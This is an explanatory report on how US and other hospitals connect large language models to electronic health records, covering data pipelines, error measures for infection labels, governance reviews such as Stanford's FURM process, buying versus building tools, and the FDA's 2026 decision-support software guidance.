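# Clinical language models in hospital record systems: adoption, local validation and accountability

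## How clinical notes become data in a hospital record system

An electronic health record is a hospital's official digital file of a patient's care. In the United States, 99% of hospitals had a certified electronic system in 2024, up from 9% in 2008, according to Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026), in *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements*. Hospitals are now connecting large language models to these files. A large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text in response to written instructions.

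Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, which includes language models, in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was drafting a note from a recording of the visit (73% of hospitals). Fewer hospitals used it on what was already in the chart. 34% used it to write discharge summaries and 33% to summarize charts for nurses handing over a patient.

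### Structured fields and free text

Part of the record consists of structured fields, which hold values in a fixed form, such as a temperature, a laboratory result or the billing code for an operation. Software can sort and count these directly. The rest is mostly free text, meaning the progress notes, operation reports and discharge letters that staff type or dictate. In *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that unstructured material makes up about 80% of record data. Their hospital in Essen, Germany, produces about 140,000 discharge letters and 2.9 million progress notes a year.

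Staff record much clinical detail, including their observations and reasoning, only in prose. *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models* argues that hospitals lack the time and people to record it in structured forms instead. The existing structured fields serve billing and daily care. A value that matters to a researcher may therefore appear in the chart inconsistently or only by implication, as *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) points out.

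In an invented example, a patient returns nine days after a bowel operation, and the surgeon types: "Lower end of incision red, cloudy drainage. Opened and packed. Start cephalexin, recheck Friday." Another surgeon would immediately recognize a probable wound infection, though the word "infection" doesn't appear. A search of the visit's structured fields would find a temperature, a follow-up code and an antibiotic order, but the order wouldn't establish an infection because surgeons order antibiotics for many reasons.

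Hospitals have long closed this gap through chart abstraction, in which trained staff read the notes and enter what they find into a form or database. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) describe this work as a costly bottleneck for patient registries and for finding people eligible for studies. Notes are not always necessary, though. Some hospitals find surgical infections by applying rules to procedure codes, bacterial cultures and prescriptions. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* reports that after hip replacement such rules save about as much work as one method that also processes notes, while another hip study got its best results from combining structured data with notes. How much the notes add probably depends on the operation and on the quality of the hospital's structured data.

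### Labels, summaries and drafts

A language model receives the note and an instruction as one piece of text and generates a continuation, rather than looking up a value in a table. The same model can therefore do different jobs, depending on the instruction. If asked to decide whether the wound became infected, it produces a label, which is a structured value, such as "infection: yes", that a model assigns after reading clinical text. If asked to condense the hospital stay, it produces a summary. If asked for a discharge letter, it produces a draft, which a clinician still has to correct and sign.

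In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) sorted 80,465 requests to Scout, a platform that Duke University's health system built for searching and summarizing charts. Summaries accounted for 40.4% of requests, retrieving facts for 15.9%, drafting or rewriting for 15.7% and extracting structured data for 10.9%. A label is the easiest of these outputs to check, since it is either right or wrong. A summary is harder to check because it may contain dozens of statements and can also go wrong by leaving something out.

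### One note through the record pipeline

The surgeon's note reaches the model through a record pipeline, the hospital's approved and logged route for data from the electronic health record. The pipeline extracts the data, processes them, and sends them to storage or a staff member's screen.

The first step is extraction, for which many pipelines use Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard that divides clinical data into small units, or resources, such as a Condition, a Procedure or an Observation. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes how the engineers behind Stanford's ChatEHR platform came to use FHIR. They began with the record's reporting database, which updates only once a night, then added live messages in another standard, HL7v2, but found the two sources hard to reconcile. FHIR gave them nearly current data. Their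 chat tool also picks up the user's login and the patient whose chart is open, which ties each request to a known user and record.

The next step is to select the relevant text. One patient's raw FHIR data can run to 800,000 lines, according to earlier work cited in *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), and much of any chart is repetition. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,630 inpatient notes in which the note's author had written only 18% of the text; 46% was copied and 36% came from templates. The team's own software, which removes templates and repeated passages, cut 47.3% of the text from the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients. In separate tests on transplant and obstetric patients, using it changed the average accuracy of extracted facts by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

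For an infection label, the pipeline might keep only the notes written between the operation and the end of the follow-up period. If those notes are still too long for the model to process at once, the pipeline can work in stages. The method in *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* splits the notes into chunks, extracts the relevant facts from each, collects them in one document and then asks for a yes-or-no answer.

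The model also cannot use data that the pipeline leaves out, which limits its results. Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, tested an infection tool at Stanford that received notes but no laboratory or imaging data. The infection specialists who worked with it said this limited its usefulness, because they rely on laboratory results, outside systems and paper documents to decide cases.

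The pipeline then joins the selected text to a prompt, the written instruction to the model. At Stanford, the prompt named the procedure and included an instruction to check the notes against the national surveillance criteria for superficial, deep and organ-space infections. The model returned a yes or no, the type of infection and a short explanation. Openly available models can run on a hospital's own computers, while proprietary ones usually have to run in an outside company's cloud (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2025, *Making shiny objects illuminating*).

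Software can check the format of a model's output before anything else happens to it. A database field that accepts only "yes" or "no" cannot use a paragraph of discussion. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that restricts the model to a FHIR-derived template during generation, then validates the result and repairs the parts that fail. To guard against invented diagnosis codes, the Essen group added a search that retrieves the ten official codes closest in meaning to the extracted term, and a smaller model that picks one of them. If even the closest code is a poor match, the system keeps the original answer.

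A well-formed answer can still be false. Clinicians at Duke who tested a language model on a discharge summary task found that it occasionally misinterpreted doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The result looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the mistake. The team changed the instruction so that the model copies medication text word for word and does no dose arithmetic.

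The output then goes to a screen, a separate database or the patient's record. Storing it in the record, where later readers and programs can use it, is called write-back. *FHIR-Former*, for example, saves its models' risk scores as FHIR RiskAssessment resources on the hospital's server. Errors matter more once they are in the record, because the next doctor or program may take an entry such as "infection: yes" for a clinician's finding unless it shows where it came from. The Stanford infection tool's positive answers first went to an infection prevention professional for review.

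Last, the pipeline keeps a log. Scout's log links every task to one user, one patient record, one response and one set of citations to the chart. If someone finds a defect months later, Duke can identify the users it may have affected.

### Pasting notes into an outside chatbot

A clinician can get a summary without any of this infrastructure by copying a note into a public chatbot. Researchers call the use of unauthorized tools "shadow AI". *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed written answers from 357 Swedish physicians, collected in the winter of 2023–24. The unauthorized tool was mainly ChatGPT, which physicians used through personal accounts on private devices for second opinions on rare cases, messages to patients and documentation. The Swedish survey included only physicians who already used AI, so it does not show how common unauthorized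 use was. In December 2025, Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* reported on a small market survey of 136 front-line health workers. That survey found that 58% had used a general-purpose AI tool for work in the past month, though not all of that use involves patient notes.

When clinical text leaves a hospital's systems, the hospital loses control of it. On May 25, 2026, during an approved research study at Loma Linda University Health in California, someone mistakenly uploaded a file with limited patient information to an external AI platform, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool*. The institution could investigate and ask the platform to delete the file.

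Pasting chart content into a language model has drawbacks besides the privacy risk. Stanford's earlier tool, SecureGPT, ran inside the organization's secure cloud, but staff still had to copy and paste chart content into it. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, found that this limited its use for long records. Staff must also choose which text to paste, and they may be in a hurry. The answer doesn't link back to the notes it was based on, and if staff use a personal account, the hospital has no log of the pasted text or the answer.

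### Four routes into the hospital

An approved tool can reach the notes in four ways. The record system's vendor may offer it as a built-in feature. Another company may sell a product that connects to the record. The hospital may build its own platform, as Duke did with Scout, usually around a commercial or openly available model. A research group may also run a batch extraction, in which a program processes a large set of notes in a single run and writes the results to a study database.

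Many hospitals get generative AI tools from more than one source. Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals using generative AI in 2025, 85% had tools from third parties, 61% had tools from their record vendor and 29% had built their own. Hospitals relied more on the record vendor for tools that depend on the chart. Of those that generated discharge summaries, 67% used only the record vendor's tools, while 83% of those with a patient-facing chatbot got it entirely from other sources.

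Batch extraction does not require the treating clinician to see the output. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) describes a system that gathers notes from one current and two older record systems through REDCap, a research database program. The system passes the notes to a language model in a self-contained software environment and keeps each row linked to the patient's record number, so researchers can trace a value back to its source. *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline* describes a pipeline that connects a model to an existing clinical outcomes database in a similar way.

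That last point is the practical difference between use in care and use in research. In care, the output concerns one patient and reaches staff who may act on it within minutes and may also notice that it is wrong. In research, a label becomes one row among thousands, and its errors can distort a study's results without anyone looking at the chart again. The same infection label can prompt a wound check and later serve as the outcome in a comparison of two antibiotics.

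At Duke, 92.5% of Scout requests concerned direct clinical care and 2.1% concerned research or registries. By contrast, only nine of the 78 published evaluations reviewed in *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) involved real clinical use. The rest relied on benchmarks, stored records or simulated workflows.

### Measuring a label's errors

Three measures describe how well a yes-or-no label performs, and an invented example shows how they relate. A hospital performs 10,000 operations, each on a different patient, and 200 patients (2%) develop an infection. This rate is realistic, as *Machine Learning–Enhanced Surveillance for Surgical Site Infections in Patients Undergoing Colon Surgery* gives a US figure of about 2% to 4% of inpatient operations. A language model processes the notes and labels each patient.

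| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 180 | 294 | 474 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,506 | 9,526 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the label flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,506 of 9,800, or 97%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here 180 of 474, or 38%.

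So a label with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity is wrong about most of the patients it flags. The reason is that uninfected patients outnumber infected ones by 49 to 1, and even a 3% error rate among 9,800 people produces more false alarms than there are infections to find. Written with prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

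If 10% of the patients had infections instead of 2%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 77%. A supplier's PPV therefore does not apply to a hospital with a different infection rate. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because at the 2% rate a program that answered "no" every time would be correct for 98% of patients, compared with 96.9% for the model in the example.

The real tool tested at Stanford had a different balance of errors. Among 5,299 operations, it flagged all 146 infections found by manual review, a sensitivity of 100%, but it also flagged 1,576 patients whom reviewers judged uninfected. Its specificity was 69.4% and its positive predictive value (PPV) was 8.48%. In a sample of 50 false alarms, Miranti and colleagues found that the model mistook harmless fluid collections for infections, misread "discharge" even where the note called it bloody or serous,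 and counted patients whose surgery was meant to treat an infection they already had.

That can be reasonable for a first screen followed by specialist review, because it leaves 1,722 charts to review instead of 5,299. If the same label were entered automatically in the patient's record, it would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. The reduction in work at Stanford may also have been smaller than those totals suggest, because the hospital already had software that narrows the list of charts for manual review.

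## Deciding whether to adopt a tool

As the Stanford infection tool shows, a hospital cannot judge a tool without considering the job it will do. *Avoiding “shiny objects” and heeding “red flags”* counts 703 new technologies that worked with the major record systems in 2022, and warns that health systems may buy novel products that don't fit their needs.

A systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, found 19 published frameworks for governing AI in health systems. Two US health systems have described their own procedures in detail. In *Standing on FURM ground*, Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) explain Stanford Health Care's procedure, FURM, which stands for Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models. In *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure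 developed by Advocate Health, a large system in the Southeast and Midwest. Both procedures start with questions for the person who wants the tool.

### Questions at intake

Reviewers first need to know what decision or dataset the output will feed. "Help with infections" is too vague, while "a list of charts that infection prevention staff read every Monday" is specific enough to assess. At Stanford, the assessment team diagrams the workflow and marks each point where the output leads to an action. Reviewers also need to consider how the output might be used later. When the Stanford team assessed a model that predicts peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the leg arteries, it warned that once a prediction is in the chart, other people will take an interest in it and may use it in unintended ways.

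The hospital also needs to consider what happens when the output is wrong, separately for false alarms and missed cases. In the invented example of 10,000 operations, the label produces 294 false alarms. On a review list, these would take staff time to read, but in a patient's record each one could lead to an unnecessary antibiotic. The 20 missed infections would make the hospital's infection rate look too low, and could delay treatment if surgeons came to rely on the label to find sick patients. Advocate requires the person proposing a tool to describe the worst case in writing.

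Reviewers then ask what the tool replaces, because current practice is the fair comparison. If staff now read every chart, the tool has to save time without missing too many cases. If the hospital relies on billing codes or a keyword search, the tool has to find infections that those methods miss. A tool that replaces pasting notes into public chatbots can meet a lower standard, because that habit is already risky. The journalist Alyx Arnett reported that ECRI, a patient-safety organization, ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026.

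Each tool also needs an owner. Advocate names a business owner for each one, who must be a clinical leader if the tool is clinical. Stanford divides the job among a representative of the clinical service, a budget owner and an application owner who looks after the computing. Without a clinical owner, a project may have nobody with the authority to change the workflow when the tool disrupts it.

The last question is what result would stop the project. Stanford's monitoring plans can include a minimum performance level that triggers retraining. A hospital can set similar limits before it sees results and before anyone has months of work to defend. For the infection label, the hospital might agree to stop if the label finds fewer infections than the existing rules do or flags more charts than staff can read.

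### From the answers to a risk tier

Reviewers at Advocate begin with ten screening questions, and the answers determine how much scrutiny a tool gets. The questions include whether errors could do more than minor harm, whether the tool supports diagnosis, treatment, coding or billing, whether it involves end-of-life care, and whether monitoring it requires advanced expertise. A tool counts as low risk only if the answer to all ten is no.

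Any other tool gets an in-depth review, in which the business owner must supply evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. The tool is moderate risk if the surrounding workflow adequately limits the possible harm, and high risk if it doesn't or if the evidence is too weak. A single high-risk answer makes the whole tool high risk. Wells and colleagues decided against a weighted score because it can understate a single serious problem. High-risk tools go to a governance committee, which can let the project proceed under the conditions for high-risk tools, restrict it to a pilot or research study, or refuse it.

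Under these rules, the infection label's risk tier depends on how it is used. It could be moderate risk if it produces a list that specialists check before anyone records an infection. It would be high risk if software wrote it into the chart without human review and patients' health could suffer. An alert to the surgeon is harder to classify because Advocate rates a "black box" as high risk whenever its use could cause more than minor harm, and its definition of a black box includes deep-learning models too complex to understand. Read literally, that rule would put most language models that influence treatment in the top tier, even where staff check every output.

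Ferreira and Rosa propose a simpler scheme. Administrative drafts and internal summaries are low risk, documents and decision-support drafts that a clinician must sign off on are moderate risk, and systems that influence diagnosis or treatment are higher risk.

Human review, which both schemes treat as protection, works only if the reviewer can catch the errors. Catching the wrong medication doses at Duke took specialist knowledge. A nurse with an hour to check 40 flagged charts may just accept the labels. Before a hospital puts a tool in a lower tier because a person will review its output, it should find out who that person will be, how long each case takes and whether the reviewer can see the original note.

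### Stanford's FURM assessment

Stanford requires a FURM assessment for every AI system that staff propose to deploy. A member of the data science team coordinates it, and specialists in clinical work, computing, finance and ethics each complete a part. The assessment has three stages, and after each one the team recommends whether to continue.

In Stage 1, the team considers whether the tool is worth having. They define the problem, the patients, the workflow and the existing alternatives, then simulate the workflow in APLUS, an open-source program that combines a model's performance with limits on staff time. Those limits can matter more than the model's performance. Suppose staff have time to read only 300 of the 474 charts that the infection label flags in a year. If they pick charts at random, they will find about 114 of the 200 infections, or 57%, although the label's sensitivity is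 90%.

Finance staff also compare projected costs and revenue with those of current practice. Ethics specialists interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives about responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoidance of harm and patient autonomy. They look for disagreements among these groups, and they or the developers propose changes to the model or workflow. A committee of Stanford's leaders reads the reports each month and decides which projects should advance.

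In stage 2, the team plans the deployment. It specifies how to test the model on past records, where the model will run, how data will reach it, who will own it and how staff will learn to use it. In stage 3, the team plans the evaluation, starting with a silent run, in which the tool processes live data but the staff who treat patients don't see its output. The team then plans a "loud" deployment, in which staff act on the output, sometimes with random assignment so that the hospital can measure the effect. The monitoring plan sets out what to measure, how often, and when to update or retire the model.

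Callahan and colleagues reported Stage 1 results for six proposals:

| Proposed use | Patients affected per year | Financial projection | Advanced to implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | about 1,400 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Estimating coronary calcium from CT scans | about 5,800 | Pays for itself | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | Needs outside support | No |
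| Screening for a severe type of heart attack | about 150 | Needs outside support | No |
| Improving inpatient documentation and coding | about 35,000 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Identifying hospital-acquired sepsis | about 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |

The committee turned down the heart attack tool because it would help few patients for its cost. The cancer proposal required full-time nurses to contact a small share of Stanford's oncology patients, but it might become affordable if it covered more types of cancer. The committee considered more than money, and Stanford can advance a tool that needs outside support if it budgets for it. Ethics reviewers found that the documentation tool, one of the two that advanced, could increase billing and so raise patients' out-of-pocket costs.

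These results show that Stanford uses the process to turn projects down, but not whether the tools it approves go on to work, because the two successful proposals had only just reached implementation. FURM also requires staff that many hospitals lack. Stanford's team could complete one stage of one assessment a month, and the simulation is the only part of Stage 1 available as software. The rest depends on interviews and on a finance department willing to share its data.

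The full assessment procedure doesn't always suit language models. When Stanford considered using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team skipped the simulation and the financial projection and reviewed only the ethical questions, so that a pilot could begin. An open-ended chat tool is even harder to assess in advance. Shah and colleagues conclude that no set of benchmarks can anticipate everything users will ask of it.

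### Building, buying or switching on a feature

A hospital can build a tool, buy one from another company or switch on a feature in its record system. These options usually differ as follows, though contracts vary.

| | Build | Buy from another company | Switch on the record vendor's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Engineers, computing and testing, often with model fees | License or usage fees, plus work to connect the product | License or usage fees, with less connection work |
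| Control | Hospital chooses the model, prompt and data | Supplier controls the product within the contract | Vendor controls most settings and updates |
| Access to test data | Hospital can run the tool on its own past records | Depends on the contract and on a test environment | Often limited, because the tool runs inside the vendor's platform |
| Dependence | On its own engineers and any outside model provider | On the supplier's prices and survival | On one company for both the record and the tool |

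The supplier's invoice can be a small part of the cost. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians a note-drafting product at no apparent extra cost per user, but needed a ten-person team to install and support it. Usage fees are also hard to predict. Microsoft can charge $0.25 per session for Dragon Copilot, and an outpatient visit counts as one session while a hospital stay may count as several. Some hospitals cover part of the price by granting the supplier commercial rights to patient records.

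A hospital that builds its own tool takes on these costs itself. Natarajan and colleagues cite one case in which servers cost more than $200,000 and staff salaries exceeded $100,000 a year. Training a model also takes expert time. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, three physicians judged each of 1,280 patient messages to create the development data. A ready-made language model avoids that training work, but the hospital pays usage fees, and the provider can change or withdraw a version. The hospital also still needs expert-labeled records to test the model.

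A hospital that builds its own tool can change which model it uses. Stanford's SecureGPT offers 18 models from five companies, and the team behind ChatEHR can match a model to each task. Stanford took more than two years to get from an experimental system in April 2023 to the wide release of ChatEHR in September 2025. Richwine and colleagues found that large hospitals, members of hospital systems and those with high operating margins were more likely to build their own generative tools. They believe that most self-developed tools adapt commercial models, for example through prompts, rather than use new ones.

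Record vendors have an advantage because clinicians already use their software. In 2025, hospitals using AI from their record vendor reported about 2.5 more uses of AI than other adopters, after adjustment for hospital characteristics. However, independent evidence about these features is scarce. *Large Language Models in Surgery* notes that much of the information about commercial record tools comes from the vendors' marketing.

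The decision on the infection label may depend mainly on whether the hospital can run the tool on a few hundred of its own past charts before signing. A buyer can ask for that right in the contract, along with notice of model changes and a way to export past outputs. Natarajan and colleagues advise hospitals to design workflows that let them replace a tool without rebuilding everything around it.

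### How hospitals decide in practice

Hospitals have adopted generative AI faster than they expected. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) covers 2,174 hospitals that answered the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey. About 32% used generative AI integrated with their record systems, and another 25% planned to within a year, which would have brought the total to a little over half by 2025. In the 2025 survey, with 2,203 hospitals in the analysis, 61% used integrated tools, and 77% used generative AI under a broader count that wasn't limited to those tools.

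Local testing is less common than adoption. A 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, which the University of Minnesota summarized, used 2023 survey data from 2,425 hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models, which estimate risks such as readmission. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test them than those using a record vendor's models. Yet 79% of model-using hospitals had models from their record vendor, according to MedTech Dive.

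In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated most or all of them for accuracy and 53% for bias. A third did not check accuracy, check bias or monitor performance for most of their models.

A much smaller survey gives a more favorable picture. The Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the research firm KLAS surveyed 25 health system executives. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that 92% of their organizations evaluate outside AI tools before deployment. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes evaluation methods ranging from formal test cases with the vendor to limited pilots and comparisons with human coders. Only 11 of the 25 executives said they had an environment for testing outside tools, and some found testing difficult when the AI is built into a vendor's platform.

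The 92% figure represents 23 people. Even if the sample of health systems had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 99%. UPMC also has an interest in the subject, since it promotes its own testing platform, Ahavi, alongside the results.

The hospital association surveys are large and weighted to represent the country, but only 51% to 55% of hospitals responded in 2024 and 2025, and one person usually answered for the whole institution. The questions about local testing concern predictive models, so they don't show how many hospitals test language models. A hospital that answered "yes" may have reviewed 30 charts or 3,000, and the answers don't show whether a poor result ever stopped a purchase.

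### The research group's decision

A research group asks many of the same questions, but the tool's output goes into a dataset and the worst outcome is usually a false finding. The project may need both ethics approval and an AI review. Advocate exempts a project from its AI review if an ethics board has approved the protocol and patients give informed consent to the use of AI. Large studies of past records often proceed without contacting patients, so they may not qualify for that exemption.

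The group must also decide where the notes will go. If the model runs on the hospital's own computers, the notes don't have to be sent to an outside company. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that several open models run locally could accurately retrieve facts from Finnish records, although clinically significant errors remained.

De-identification, the removal of details that could identify a patient, reduces the harm if data leak, but it can also remove information the task needs. An infection label depends on the number of days since the operation, so deleting every date would make some cases impossible to judge. Shifting all of one patient's dates by the same amount preserves the interval. Free text can still identify someone through an unusual injury or occupation, so the group should keep access controls even after removing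 names.

Whether to use a model depends on the study. For a few hundred patients, reading the charts by hand may take less work than building and testing a pipeline. For infections after hip replacement, a group should try rules based on structured data first. A model is more useful when the cohort is large and the fact appears mainly in prose, or when researchers need many facts from the same chart. Natarajan and colleagues cite a study in which putting 50 questions into one prompt cut the cost up to 17-fold compared with asking them separately.

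The group can compare the options on the same sample of charts. In the 10,000-operation example, if the group manually reviews only the charts the model flags, it reads 474 charts instead of 10,000, confirms 180 infections and misses 20. That may be acceptable for comparing two antibiotics if the missed cases fall evenly between them, but it would be a poor method for a study that needs every infection. If billing codes find the same cases in the sample, the group has no reason to use the model.

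### Moving quickly or waiting

The strongest practical reason to move quickly is that staff are already using these tools, and a hospital that offers nothing approved leaves them with public chatbots. Leaders and developers whom Wells and colleagues interviewed worried that a bureaucratic review process would leave their health system behind. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* recommends that hospitals put low-risk AI directly into use and review it afterwards, so that patients don't wait for its benefits. According to a news story in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), Penn Medicine built its own chart tool, Chart Hero, because the products available at the time produced only fixed summaries and the team preferred to start learning at once.

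The same story also gives hospitals a reason to wait. By the time it was published, a company had announced a product with a similar chat feature, so a hospital that waited might have bought what Penn had to build. Waiting also gives other institutions time to publish results from real clinical use, which are still rare. Mistakes are also expensive. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that putting a single model into a workflow costs more than $200,000.

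Hospitals that evaluate their models more thoroughly seem to have been somewhat slower to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues found that among hospitals that tested most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them, 40% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40% planned to within a year. Among hospitals that did only one of those three things, 61% already used it and 18% planned to. The survey did not measure whether the slower adopters ended up with better tools.

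The case for adopting a tool quickly is strongest for low-risk uses, where mistakes are minor and easy to see, and weakest for write-back. Hospitals can expand use in steps. Stanford gave ChatEHR's chat interface to 15 people in January 2025, had more than 150 users by June, and opened it to about 7,000 physicians and other advanced clinicians in September. Duke ran a trial and a limited launch before it released Scout across its hospitals in July 2026. Yeh and colleagues note that such an expansion requires planning for computing capacity, training, incident reporting and monitoring. A hospital with the infection label could start with a list for its infection specialists and keep write-back off until it has measured the label's errors on its own patients.

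## Finding out which rules apply

A tool's legal status depends largely on its intended use, so a hospital can start from the answers it collected at intake. The infection label may fall under different rules if it is used to produce a weekly list for infection specialists than if it is used to alert surgeons, even with the same model and prompt. A hospital that builds its own tool has to work out which rules apply without a supplier's help.

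### The US exclusion for decision-support software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on the exclusion, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of it. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

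1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
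4. It lets those professionals review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads only notes should easily stay within the limits on input, but adding other data from the record system can break them. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the FDA regards the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate visits are generally acceptable, while hourly heart rate and oxygen readings are not. The software can use a radiologist's written report but not the scan itself. If a hospital added wound photographs to the infection label's input, the label would no longer qualify, even if the model were unchanged.

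The requirement that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation is harder for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended users and patients, the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data for the patient. One FDA example is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program remains a device because clinicians can't see which information it took from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables mattered most.

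A hospital that uses a general-purpose commercial model may be unable to describe the model's training data at all. The model can explain its answer, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer. The FDA accepts other approaches if they let the clinician independently review the basis for the answer. For the infection label, the most useful approach is probably to show the sentences in the notes that support the answer, with their dates and authors, alongside the results of local validation.

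Urgency alone can rule out the exclusion. The FDA says clinicians making a critical, time-sensitive decision are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure.

### What changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, and on January 29 it issued a version with a minor correction. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Another law firm, Cooley, describes the January 6 changes as incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

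The most important change for language models concerns software that gives one answer. In 2022, the FDA said that software had to offer a list of options to qualify as non-device software, and that giving a single diagnosis or a risk score for a particular disease made it a device. The agency still says that a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" fails the criterion on recommendations. But it now does not plan to enforce the device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

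The FDA also broadened its interpretation of "medical information". In 2022 it limited the term to information that clinicians would normally discuss with each other or with a patient. Other information can now qualify if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to care.

Enforcement discretion gives a hospital less security than the exclusion. Software that meets all four criteria is not a device under the statute. The FDA could regulate it as one only by finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and then issuing a final order. Software under enforcement discretion may still be a device, and the FDA can withdraw the policy by issuing new guidance. The guidance is also not binding on anyone, so a hospital should record whether it is relying on the exclusion or on enforcement discretion.

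### Three tools under the criteria

A **note summary** is the easiest case. The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can qualify as non-device software, and it counts discharge summaries as medical information. A summary that restates the chart and links each statement to its source should meet the criteria. It could count as a device if it also warns that the patient may have sepsis, because the FDA treats software as a device when it detects a life-threatening condition and alerts staff.

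Chat platforms are harder to classify because users decide what to ask. One product can contain both device and non-device functions, and the FDA assesses the device functions separately. If a user asks a platform like Duke's Scout to list a patient's past operations, the answer is plainly a summary, but if they ask for the most likely diagnosis, the answer is closer to a diagnostic output. Because the criteria depend on intended use, the hospital needs to look at both what the supplier promotes the tool for and how staff use it.

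A list that infection specialists use only to count infections is probably not a device function, because nobody uses it to diagnose or treat a patient. The same may be true of a label that goes only into a research dataset, although the FDA has separate guidance on health record data in studies submitted to it.

A flag sent to the surgeon is harder to classify. "Infection: yes" looks like a specific diagnostic output, so the hospital would have to rely on enforcement discretion. One of the FDA's examples is software that may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In the invented example of 10,000 operations, 62% of flagged patients have no infection, so a hospital could hardly argue that the alternatives are improbable. Softer wording may not help, because the FDA says that software gives a specific diagnostic output when it spots a "possible heart rhythm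 irregularity" and recommends follow-up testing, though that program also fails because it analyzes a pattern.

A better design would show the surgeon the relevant passages and a list of possible next steps, such as examining the wound or taking a culture. The FDA accepts lists of follow-up options if they don't replace or direct the clinician's judgment. Automatically writing "infection: yes" to the record would be much harder to defend, since no professional would review the answer first. An alert about suspected sepsis after surgery would be a device under the FDA's example.

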